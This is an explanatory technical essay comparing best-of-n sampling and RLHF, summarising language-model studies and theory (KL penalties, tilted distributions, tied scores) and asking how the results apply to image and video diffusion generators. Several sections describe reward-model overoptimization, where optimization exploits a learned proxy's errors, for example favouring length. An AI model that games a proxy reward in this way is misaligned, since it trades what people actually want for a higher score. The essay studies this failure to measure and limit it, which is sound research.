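# Best-of-n versus RLHF: what language-model evidence says about image and video generation

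## The two methods and the two kinds of generator

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways of getting better output from a trained generative model. In best-of-n, a program draws n samples for the same prompt, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the model. In RLHF, developers collect people's choices between pairs of outputs, fit a scoring model to those choices, and adjust the generator's weights until its outputs score well. Researchers have compared the two mostly on language models, where best-of-n has often done about as well as RLHF despite being much simpler.

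*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) frames the choice between reinforcement learning (RL) and best-of-n for an image generator in terms of compute. RL requires training once, after which the tuned model uses the same compute per image as before. Best-of-n needs no training, but every image takes about n times as much compute. Both methods can produce large gains. On GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions, the RL method of *Flow-GRPO* (2025) raised the score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95, while best-of-2048 raised the score of a different model, SANA 1.5, from 0.81 to 0.96. Because the two models began from different scores, these figures do not show which method is better, and generating 2,048 images per prompt would be excessive for most services. Language models generate samples quite differently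 from image models, so how much of the language-model evidence applies to images depends on which parts of the comparison rely on how samples are generated.

### Drawing n samples and keeping one

Suppose the prompt is "a red cube to the left of a blue ball" and n is 4. The generator draws four images, a scoring program gives them 0.31, 0.88, 0.42 and 0.67, and the user receives the second, which scored highest. Nothing carries over to the next prompt, for which the generator must again draw four images. Lambert (2025) stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that best-of-n is a way of sampling and does not modify the underlying model.

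Papers on language models use "rejection sampling" for two different methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give it and "reranking" as synonyms for best-of-n. Lambert reserves it for a training method in which developers fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answers. Readers can tell which method a result concerns by checking whether the researchers updated the model's weights. If they did, the result is evidence about training, and a generator that only draws more samples may not reproduce it.

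Best-of-n involves a picker and a judge. The picker is the scorer that chooses among the n samples; in the example, it is the program that gave the second image 0.88. The judge is the person or program that decides whether the chosen sample is good. If a person judges the second image and finds the cube on the right of the ball, best-of-4 has failed on this prompt, even if the third image was correct. When the same scorer fills both roles, the measured result cannot fall as n grows, because the highest of five scores is never lower than the highest of the first four. A rise in the result is then weak evidence that the images got better.

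In their text experiments, Gao and colleagues used scoring models of different sizes to pick outputs and to judge them. Because human labels are expensive, a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters replaced human judges, and smaller models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, picked the outputs. For images, Bhatnagar used different kinds of model for the two roles. The main picker was a vision-language model (a language model that also reads images), which answered one yes/no question about whether the image showed the prompt. The probability of "yes" was the score. A second vision-language model and an object detector were the judges, and an image counted as correct only when it passed both. People also checked selected images by hand.

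Best-of-n would make no picking errors if the picker had the judge's verdict on every sample in advance. With four samples, this perfect picker would succeed whenever at least one was correct. Nobody can deploy such a picker, but its success rate is an upper bound for any real one.

Users can also do the selecting in best-of-n, as when they choose among the several results that Midjourney and most other popular image generators show for each prompt. According to Lambert, the companies then use these choices to fine-tune their models with RLHF.

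### Training on a learned reward

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, the reward. For the cube and the ball, it might return 2.0 for a correct image and 1.0 for one with the objects swapped. People rarely supply such numbers directly. They compare two outputs and say which is better, and the training procedure looks for rewards that explain the choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model:

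P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two outputs have rewards of 2.0 and 1.0, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 73%. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because the prediction depends only on the difference between them. A reward of 2.0 therefore has no meaning by itself, and raw rewards from two separately trained reward models aren't comparable.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied this procedure to summaries of Reddit posts and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. On a subset of the comparisons, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A reward model fitted to such data estimates a judgement on which careful people differ about one time in four, and its errors affect both best-of-n and RLHF.

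RLHF uses the reward model as a training signal. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an RL algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well and lowers the probability of those that do not. Left to itself this process can drift a long way from the original model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model, as Liu and colleagues explain. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and the quantity they maximise is

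average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

where the reference model is usually the model as it stood before RL, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for it. It encourages the model to keep exploring instead of collapsing onto one type of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those that the reward model saw during its own training.

KL here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. To compute it, one takes each possible output, finds the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, and averages these logarithms using the tuned model's probabilities as weights. Suppose that for "a cat on a chair" the reference model puts the cat on the chair in half of its images and beside the chair in the other half,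 and that the tuned model puts it on the chair 90% of the time. Treating these as the only two possible outputs, the divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Swapping the two models gives 0.51, so the order matters. The usual RLHF penalty puts the tuned model first, so it heavily penalizes the tuned model for producing outputs that the reference model almost never produces.

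To see the penalty's effect in the same example, suppose a cat on the chair earns a reward of 1, a cat beside it earns 0, and β is 0.5. The reference model scores 0.5. The 90% model scores 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.37, or about 0.72. A model that puts the cat on the chair every time has a divergence of 0.69 and scores only 0.65. Training under this penalty therefore stops short of perfect accuracy by design, and an RL result with a large β may understate what RL could do. Best-of-n also shifts the distribution of what users receive, by an amount given by a formula in n, but it doesn't change the weights.

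Much of the RL on image generators uses a reward with no human preferences in it. *Flow-GRPO*'s score of 0.95 came from training on the GenEval detector itself, which checks whether the requested objects are present and in the right places. Lambert classifies this kind of training separately, as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Comparing best-of-n with a GenEval-trained model gives direct evidence about RL on an automatic check but less direct evidence about RLHF, because a learned estimate of taste and an object check can each go wrong in ways the other can't.

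### How each generator makes a sample

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, and the sampler draws one, which becomes part of the output and of the input for the next position. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 make an answer with probability 0.27. This makes the KL divergence easy to estimate. Developers sample answers from the tuned model, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and average the difference. The reward usually comes only at the end of an answer. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, rewarded only complete summaries.

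Diffusion and flow models, the main subject here, work on the whole image at once. The sampler starts with a latent, a large array of numbers that represents a compressed image, filled with Gaussian noise. The network takes the noisy latent and the prompt as input and predicts the direction in which each number should change. The sampler takes a small step in that direction and repeats the process. After the last step, a separate network, the decoder, turns the latent into pixels. A video generator of this type does the same with a latent that covers many frames.

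In its simplest form, which goes by the name of an Euler step, the update is

new latent = old latent + predicted velocity × step size

If one number in the latent is 0.80, the predicted velocity is −0.5 and the sampler takes 40 equal steps, that number moves to 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.025 = 0.7875. Bhatnagar made the Stable Diffusion images this way, with 40 Euler steps of unequal size at 512 × 512 pixels. The number of steps can differ between training and use. For a video model, *Wan-R1* (2026) reports 30 steps per sample while collecting training data and 50 at evaluation. *Flow-GRPO* cut training samples to 10 steps, which made sampling faster but the images worse.

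The update above approximates an ordinary differential equation (ODE) and adds no randomness, so the starting noise completely determines the image. A sampler can instead follow a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds fresh noise at every step (*Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, 2026) and corrects the velocity to compensate. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) and *GLASS Flows* (2025) both describe ODE and SDE samplers for the same trained model, although the survey *Generative Models* (2026) associates flow models with ODEs and diffusion models with SDEs, as introductions to the two families often do. In theory the two samplers produce the same distribution of images, but in practice the distributions can differ somewhat because the network's predictions are imperfect and the number of steps is finite.

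RL needs varied attempts at the same task, but a deterministic sampler always produces the same output from the same starting noise. *Flow-GRPO* therefore converts the ODE into an SDE with the same theoretical distribution before training begins. Best-of-n doesn't need this added noise. With an ODE sampler, best-of-16 means trying 16 starting noises, which users know as seeds. A common mistake is to leave the seed fixed, which makes all 16 images the same. The equivalent mistake with a language model is to sample at temperature zero, which always takes the most probable token. Seeds also help when comparing models, and Bhatnagar gave the base model and the RL-tuned model the same starting noise for each comparison.

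Best-of-n and RLHF can be defined the same way for both kinds of generator. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, write the RLHF objective for a diffusion model exactly as for text, with a reward and a KL penalty, and define drawing n independent candidates the same way. They also note that a diffusion model does not represent the probability of a finished image explicitly, so developers cannot compute the penalty directly and must use a substitute, such as a divergence between whole denoising paths.

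Conclusions from language models may not hold for diffusion and flow models, which differ in three ways. Their latents are continuous, whereas text is a sequence of tokens from a finite list. An image reward model can often supply a gradient, which a training or search procedure can use to change the image, the noise or the weights to raise the reward, whereas ordinary RLHF on text uses only the score. Sampling also refines the whole image at once instead of producing it token by token. Halfway through, an image model has a noisy version of the entire picture, from which it can predict a rough preview of the result, while a language model has only the first half of an answer.

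Some image generators do produce tokens. The original DALL·E, which OpenAI presented in 2021, represented an image as a grid of codes from a fixed list and predicted the codes one after another, as a language model predicts words. A decoder then turned the grid into pixels. Other token-based models fill in many positions at once over several rounds, and some systems use a token model to plan the image and a diffusion model to render it. The language-model evidence applies more directly to a generator like DALL·E, because it doesn't use continuous latents and it decodes token by token. A model's documentation normally shows which kind it is. Mentions of denoising steps, a noise schedule or an Euler sampler indicate a diffusion or flow model, while a codebook or a vocabulary of image tokens indicates a token model.

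## State what the language-model experiments found

Three direct comparisons of best-of-n and RL on language models had different results. Best-of-n won one, RL won another, and in the third, the two methods produced similar quality once the researchers had matched them on reward. The comparisons also differed in the size of n, the reward, the judge, and whether the researchers compared the methods at equal reward, equal KL divergence or equal compute. The claim that best-of-n does about as well as RLHF needs to specify these details before anyone can test it on an image generator.

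All three used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. In all three, the base model was a supervised model, meaning a language model already fine-tuned on example answers. Best-of-n sampled from that model, and PPO started training from it.

### Three direct comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with a limit of 48 tokens. For best-of-n, they drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from a supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters. For PPO, they varied β, the strength of the KL penalty, and a smaller β led to a higher average reward. At a given average reward, human labellers judged the two methods' summaries similar in quality, although the PPO models had moved farther from the supervised model in KL divergence. The paper reports the quality result in one sentence of an appendix,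 without the underlying data, so readers can't tell how close the match was or whether it held at the highest rewards.

Comparing the two methods at equal reward doesn't show which n makes best-of-n as good as RL. Suppose that a PPO model reaches an average reward of 1.5, best-of-16 reaches 1.1 and best-of-200 reaches 1.5. The finding implies that people would like the best-of-200 summaries about as much as the PPO ones. It doesn't show how much they would like the best-of-16 summaries, and 16 samples is closer to what a service could afford.

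Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, found an advantage for best-of-n on a longer task. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to search the web through a text-only browser and then write a paragraph with references. They collected about 6,000 human demonstrations for the supervised model to imitate, and trained the reward model on about 16,000 comparisons. With the largest model (175 billion parameters), people preferred the best-of-64 answer to a single answer from the supervised model 68% of the time, and the RL model's answer to the supervised model's 58% of the time.

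Both figures are relative to the same baseline and don't compare best-of-64 with RL directly, but the Bradley–Terry–Luce model gives a rough estimate of that comparison. Best-of-64's 68% preference rate corresponds to a reward advantage over the baseline of ln(0.68/0.32) ≈ 0.75, and RL's 58% to ln(0.58/0.42) ≈ 0.32. The difference of 0.43 implies that people would choose the best-of-64 answer over the RL answer about 61% of the time.

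Best-of-64 also used about 64 times as much sampling compute, which Nakano and colleagues list among the possible reasons for its lead. Another is that 64 attempts let the model visit many more websites, and the reward model could then pick the attempt that turned out best. The reward model had also learned mostly from supervised and best-of-n answers, which may have made it harder for best-of-n to exploit than for RL. Finally, RL needs hyperparameter tuning, which best-of-n does not. These last two reasons could apply to an image generator working from a fixed prompt, but the one about websites does not.

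Drawing 64 samples from the RL model instead of the supervised model brought little further gain. Nakano and colleagues suggest that RL had made the model's answers less varied, which hurts exploration. They also report that tuning the supervised model's training length and sampling temperature closed much of the gap they first saw between it and the RL model. An image study could overstate the gain from RL in the same way if it compares an RL-tuned model with a base model without tuning the sampling settings.

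PPO did best in the comparison that Dubois, Li and colleagues ran for *AlpacaFarm* (2023). They started with LLaMA 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of instructions and answers. They then collected preferences on answers to another 10,000 instructions, once from people and once from simulated judges, which were other language models prompted to choose between answers. They scored each method by its win rate, the share of 805 test instructions on which the judges preferred its answer to that of Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

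| Method | Win rate with human feedback and human judges (%) | Win rate with simulated feedback and simulated judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 44.3 ± 1.7 | 36.7 ± 1.7 |
| Best-of-1024 | 50.7 ± 1.8 | 45.0 ± 1.7 |
| PPO | 55.1 ± 1.7 | 46.8 ± 1.8 |

The ± values are about one standard error for 805 judgements. PPO leads by 4.4 points with human judges, with a standard error of about 2.5 if the measurements are independent. This suggests but does not establish a real difference. The simulated lead of 1.8 points is well within the noise. The n used for the human-judged best-of-n result is also unclear, because the main results list 50.7% under best-of-1024 and a later table gives 51% for best-of-16.

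Length accounts for an unknown part of the gains from both best-of-n and PPO. The supervised model's answers averaged 278 characters, the best-of-16 answers averaged 570, and PPO also lengthened the answers. People preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time. An image reward model could have a similar bias, for example towards saturated colours, and both methods would then raise the reward partly through that bias.

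Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of best-of-n and PPO. In one variant, Dubois and colleagues used a single GPT-4 prompt instead of the varied pool of simulated judges, both to generate the training preferences and to score the results. The prompt's judgments matched people's about as often as people agreed with each other, but best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the result with people. Win rates also kept rising as the methods optimized harder against the reward model, whereas with human feedback they rose and then fell. Dubois and colleagues attributed the difference to the prompt's judgments being almost always consistent, which let a reward model learn them more accurately than the preferences of people who disagree.

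They also fine-tuned the supervised model on its own best-of-n answers, a method called expert iteration. Its win rate with human judges was 45.7%, 5 points below best-of-n. Results for best-of-n therefore don't necessarily apply to a model trained on the selected samples.

### How the true reward rises and falls

In all three comparisons, both methods could exploit the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues measured how this exploitation changes as each method optimizes more strongly against the reward model. They used a gold model in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of those pairs. Best-of-n used the proxy to pick an answer, and RL used it as the reward. The generator was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, or 6 billion in some runs.

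They plotted the gold reward against the KL divergence from the supervised model. For RL they measured the divergence during training. For best-of-n they calculated it from n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000, the largest n they tried. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gain in gold reward over the supervised model:

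best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

RL: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a sets how steeply the gold reward rises, and b sets how strongly overoptimization reduces it. Their values depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. They were less confident in the RL formula near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

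Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). The RL curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a gain of b × d. In an example with invented values, best-of-n has a = 1 and b = 0.2, and RL has a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. Best-of-n then peaks at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or an n of about 1,400, with a gain of 1.25. RL reaches the same gain at 13.6 nats and peaks at 1.48 after about 55 nats. The measured curves also showed RL improving the gold reward and overoptimizing more slowly per nat, and reaching a higher peak.

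One of their examples shows overoptimization on a single prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked an answer about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes that scored well on both. Scores on single prompts are erratic like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

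Gold reward peaked higher when the proxy was larger or trained on more data. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The generator's size mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than the smaller one because it was better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for the shape of the curves. The first treats the proxy score as the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. An answer 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, only 1 point above average on gold, because the other point is noise. Such noise shrinks the gain but never reverses it. They suggest that the fall comes from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were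 always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

Gao and colleagues found that RL used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward. Even then, RL at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n, and it later reached a higher peak in gold reward.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also warns against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Changes unrelated to the reward, such as preferring one synonym to another, increase the KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward score. A small, well-targeted change can affect the scores substantially while adding little KL. If RL has moved a model by 50 nats and best-of-n by 5, it doesn't follow that RL has optimized ten times as much.

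In their setup, the KL penalty raised the proxy reward that RL could reach at a given KL, but it did not measurably improve the gold reward at that KL. Its effect on the gold reward resembled stopping training early. They therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other RL runs, unlike most RLHF in practice. They caution that the penalty's effect could be sensitive to hyperparameters.

The gold model also limits the study. It always gives the same answer to the same question, and the study doesn't measure any difference between its scores and what people want. *AlpacaFarm*'s result with the single GPT-4 prompt suggests that consistency in the feedback can matter a good deal.

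### What later studies changed

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) asked whether overoptimization depends on having a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods, the best known being direct preference optimization (DPO), train the generator directly on the preference pairs. They raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, with the original model as the reference. The team trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, mainly on the Reddit summaries, using three such methods and seven strengths of KL control. GPT-4 judged the outputs.

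Rafailov and colleagues found that language models still overoptimize under direct alignment, which doesn't use a separate reward model. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, as in RLHF. With weak KL control, models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model overoptimized almost at once, whereas Gao and colleagues had found that generator size made little difference under RL. Developers also use direct alignment on image generators, and Rafailov and colleagues remark that overoptimization has persisted there, though they ran no image experiment.

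The RL formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The shape of a fitted curve is therefore weak evidence about which method produced it. The main experiments did not include best-of-n, so they provide evidence about overoptimization but not about the comparison with best-of-n.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the law. In their version the achievable gain grows roughly as

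√ min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL budget in nats. The reasoning behind ln M is short. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. Even a perfect reading of the data can therefore do no better than find the best of those 2M answers. If the true rewards are independent and normally distributed, as the theory assumes, the best of 2M lies at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the average.

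Collecting more comparisons therefore has steeply diminishing returns. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises ln M from 8.0 to 12.6, which increases its square root by only about a quarter. The formula also suggests a KL budget that grows with ln M, since optimizing beyond that budget brings no further achievable gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and ln M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to separate the two forms. With the larger proxies, √(ln M) fitted better than ln M. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse.

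They report that the law also holds for an idealized form of RL. They gave each of 8,192 samples from the base model a weight that grew exponentially with its proxy reward. This approximates the tilted distribution, the best possible outcome of RL with a KL penalty. They did not train a model by RL and leave that test to future work, so their result can't show whether real RL training still uses far more KL than best-of-n, as it did for Gao and colleagues.

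### Three claims to test on images

The experiments support three separate claims. All three rest on evidence from token-by-token language models, fairly short text, and reward models trained on preferences. The evidence comparing best-of-n directly with PPO-trained models is narrower still, because three of the four studies came from OpenAI and used GPT-3 models.

1. At equal learned reward, best-of-n and PPO give output of similar quality. The evidence is the unpublished comparison by Stiennon and colleagues and the approximate match that Gao and colleagues found with a gold model. Without the words "at equal learned reward" the claim fails, as *WebGPT* and *AlpacaFarm* show by disagreeing about the winner. It becomes empty if the reward is also the judge. When an object detector both trains an image model and grades it, equal reward means equal measured quality by definition. A paper has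 this problem if it reports the same score as its training reward and as its result.

2. Best-of-n reaches a given reward with less KL divergence than PPO. Here the KL is between distributions of finished answers, which token probabilities make easy to estimate. Suppose an image paper puts its RL-tuned model 40 nats from the base model, while the formula gives 1.8 nats for best-of-16. If the 40 nats refer to whole denoising paths, the two numbers measure different things. Even a like-for-like gap would not make best-of-n the better method, because RL reached the higher gold reward in the study by Gao and colleagues.

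3. Both methods overoptimize a learned reward when they push far enough. The turning point depends on the reward model and its data, so no safe value of n carries over from text to images. The claim concerns learned rewards, and experiments with exactly checkable answers ask instead how often at least one of n samples is correct. Seeing the decline also takes a judge that doesn't share the picker's errors. If an image team picks and judges with two scorers trained on the same preference data, its curve may keep rising with n while the images get worse. The sign of this is that people's ratings of the selected images stall or fall as the judge's score climbs.

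## Separate the results that hold for any generator

Some mathematical results about best-of-n follow from the sampling procedure alone, so they hold for images and video as well as text, and can be used without new experiments. Other theorems that papers cite alongside them assume that the output is a long sequence of tokens, so they don't carry over.

### How best-of-n reweights the base model

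For a given prompt, an image's reward quantile, u, is the share of all the images the base model could make that score lower, so an image at u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of them. If ties never occur, the quantile of an image drawn at random from the base model is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever scale the reward uses.

Best-of-n returns an image at or below quantile u only if all n draws fall there, which has probability u^n. The slope of u^n gives the density of the winner's quantile. For a single draw that density is 1 everywhere, so best-of-n multiplies the density of an image at quantile u by

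n × u^(n−1)

With n = 4, the multiplier is 4 at the top, 0.5 at the median and 0.004 at u = 0.1. It passes 1 at u = 0.63, so best-of-4 makes the top 37% of images more common and the rest rarer.

Best-of-n can multiply the probability of an output by at most n. If the base model draws a correct clock face once in 1,000 images, best-of-16 delivers one at most 1.6% of the time, even with a perfect picker. RL has no such cap in principle, because training can make a rare output common.

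The win rate is the chance that the best-of-n image outscores a fresh sample from the base model. It equals the winner's average quantile, n/(n + 1). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter argument. The n candidates and the fresh sample are n + 1 independent draws, each equally likely to score highest, and n of them belong to best-of-n.

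The KL divergence from the base model is the average logarithm of the multiplier over the images that best-of-n returns. That average is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u, and the average of ln u for the winner is −1/n. The result is the formula that Gao and colleagues used:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL from the base model (nats) | Win rate against the base model | Chance that the result is in the base model's top 10% |
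|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 34% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 81% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 99.9% |

These win rates use the picker's own scores and hold for any picker without ties, including one that scores images at random. If a paper reports that best-of-16 beat the base model 94% of the time by the picker's score, that result follows from n/(n + 1) and gives no information about the images. A separate judge will usually give a lower win rate, and the difference shows how much the picker and the judge disagree.

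### When scores tie

Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. The true value can be far lower when outputs repeat or scores tie. If several candidates share the top score, choosing one of them at random favors none of them, so selection shifts the distribution less than the formula implies.

A pass/fail reward is the extreme case. Suppose that an object detector passes 40% of the base model's images and n is 8. All eight fail with probability 0.6^8, or 1.7%, so best-of-8 returns a passing image 98.3% of the time. The relative frequencies of the passing images stay as they were, and the same goes for the failing ones. Only the pass rate changes, and the divergence is

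0.983 × ln(0.983/0.4) + 0.017 × ln(0.017/0.6) ≈ 0.82 nats

The formula gives 1.20. As n grows, the true divergence levels off at ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, while the formula rises without limit. The win rate is also lower than n/(n + 1). If a tie counts as half a win, as it does for Beirami and colleagues, best-of-8 wins 79% of the time instead of 88.9%.

A language model can produce ties by repeating itself. When Beirami and colleagues asked one for the capital of France, the formula was already loose at n of about 20. A diffusion model with continuous latents practically never makes the same image twice, so ties in image work come from the scorer. Likely sources are a pass/fail detector, a five-point rating, or a vision-language model whose probability of "yes" rounds to 1.00 for many images. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) notes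 that a scorer with many tied top scores keeps the KL of best-of-n small even at moderate n.

A team can check for ties at the top score by scoring a few hundred images from the base model. If a share s of them gets the top score, best-of-n's KL divergence from the base model cannot exceed ln(1/s). If 30% do, the limit is 1.2 nats. Ten draws then include a top-scoring image 97% of the time, so drawing more uses more compute but changes almost nothing.

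Beirami and colleagues point out that published curves of reward against KL that rely on the formula place best-of-n too far from the base model. Correcting this error makes best-of-n look better, so the finding that it reaches a given reward with less KL than PPO still holds.

### The best possible result of RLHF

Exactly one distribution over images maximises the RLHF objective of average reward minus β times the KL divergence, here measured from the base model. To find it, write p for the base distribution, r for the reward and q for any candidate distribution. The objective is then the average, over images drawn from q, of

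r − β × ln(q/p)

Because r equals β × ln(e^(r/β)), the same quantity is

−β × ln( q / (p × e^(r/β)) )

Let Z be the total of p × e^(r/β) over all images. Dividing by Z turns p × e^(r/β) into a probability distribution,

q* = p × e^(r/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

β × ln Z − β × KL(q ‖ q*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The second is zero when q equals q* and negative otherwise, so q* is the unique optimum. q* is called the tilted distribution because it tilts the base distribution towards high rewards, steeply when β is small.

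*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof and uses its last line to show that any distribution other than q* falls short of the optimum by exactly β times its KL divergence from q*.

In the earlier example of the cat and the chair, where β was 0.5, the tilted distribution multiplies the odds of a cat on the chair by e^(1/0.5), or 7.4. This raises the probability from 50% to 88%. The objective at 88% is 0.717, so the 90% model, at 0.716, was almost optimal.

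With a pass/fail reward like this one, best-of-n produces exactly a tilted distribution, because both methods change only the proportion of passes. Best-of-3 puts the cat on the chair 87.5% of the time, the same rate as the RLHF optimum for a β of 0.51. When the reward can take more than two values, the two methods generally produce different distributions.

### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

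Both methods multiply the base density by a factor that rises with the reward. For best-of-n the factor is n × u^(n−1), and for the tilted distribution it is e^(r/β)/Z. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, used this common form to find the distribution with the highest win rate against the base model at a given KL. Because the win rate is the average of the quantile u, that distribution is a tilted distribution with u in place of r.

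At every n, the win rate of best-of-n is within one percentage point of the optimum for the same KL. The gap is widest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimum, by Gui and colleagues' formulas, is 67.6%. At n = 4, the win rates are 80.0% and 80.4%. The theorem assumes that rewards vary continuously, so that ties never occur. This is an approximation for language models, which Gui and colleagues justify by the very large number of possible answers. The assumption is often more accurate for a diffusion model with a learned reward.

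Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) found in *BOND* that best-of-n without ties is exactly the RLHF optimum when β is 1/(n − 1) and the reward is ln u, where u is the fraction of the generator's outputs that score lower. The match is exact because e^((n−1) × ln u) equals u^(n−1). This reward rises fastest at low u. Moving an image from u = 0.01 to 0.1 adds 2.3, while moving one from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 0.1. The reward also depends only on rank. If a picker's scores are all positive and a developer squares them, best-of-n returns the same images, but RL on the squared scores has a different optimum than RL on the original scores.

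Ordinary RLHF uses the raw reward, and there the gap depends on how the rewards are spread. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved a ceiling for every method. If the base model's rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, no distribution at a given KL can raise the average reward by more than

σ × √(2 × KL)

where σ is the standard deviation for normal rewards, and a similar measure of spread otherwise. With normal rewards, the tilted distribution reaches this ceiling. At the 1.84 nats of best-of-16, the ceiling is 1.92 standard deviations. The best of 16 normal draws lies 1.77 above the average, so best-of-16 achieves 92% of the possible gain.

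The gap can be much wider when a few outputs score far above the rest. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible outputs, in which best-of-n stays well below the optimum until n is about 50. The values for n = 4 are below, with β chosen so that the tilted distribution has the same KL as best-of-n, 0.42 nats.

| | Reward | Base model | Best-of-4 | Tilted distribution |
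|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor output | 0.016 | 75% | 32% | 47% |
| Fair output | 0.164 | 20% | 50% | 19% |
| Excellent output | 0.820 | 5% | 19% | 34% |
| Average reward | | 0.086 | 0.239 | 0.318 |
| Win rate against the base model | | 50% | 72% | 67% |

Best-of-4 raises average reward about two thirds as much as the tilted distribution does, yet it has the higher win rate. It mostly replaces poor outputs with fair ones, which wins comparisons but adds little reward. Which method comes out ahead can therefore depend on the measure. If an image study finds best-of-n ahead on win rate and RL ahead on average reward, both findings may be correct. A histogram of the base model's rewards will show whether a few high scores explain the difference.

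*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses soft best-of-n, a variant that picks one of the n samples at random with probability proportional to e^(r/β). As n grows, the distribution of the chosen sample approaches the tilted distribution, and the divergence between the two shrinks like 1/n.

The result that needs the most care is the proof in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) that best-of-n and the RLHF optimum become equivalent in a certain limit. The proof assumes that the output is a sequence of m symbols, each drawn independently from the same distribution, and that the reward is a sum over the symbols. If n grows as e^(m × δ), where δ is the KL budget per symbol, the divergence between the two methods, divided by m, goes to zero as m goes to infinity.

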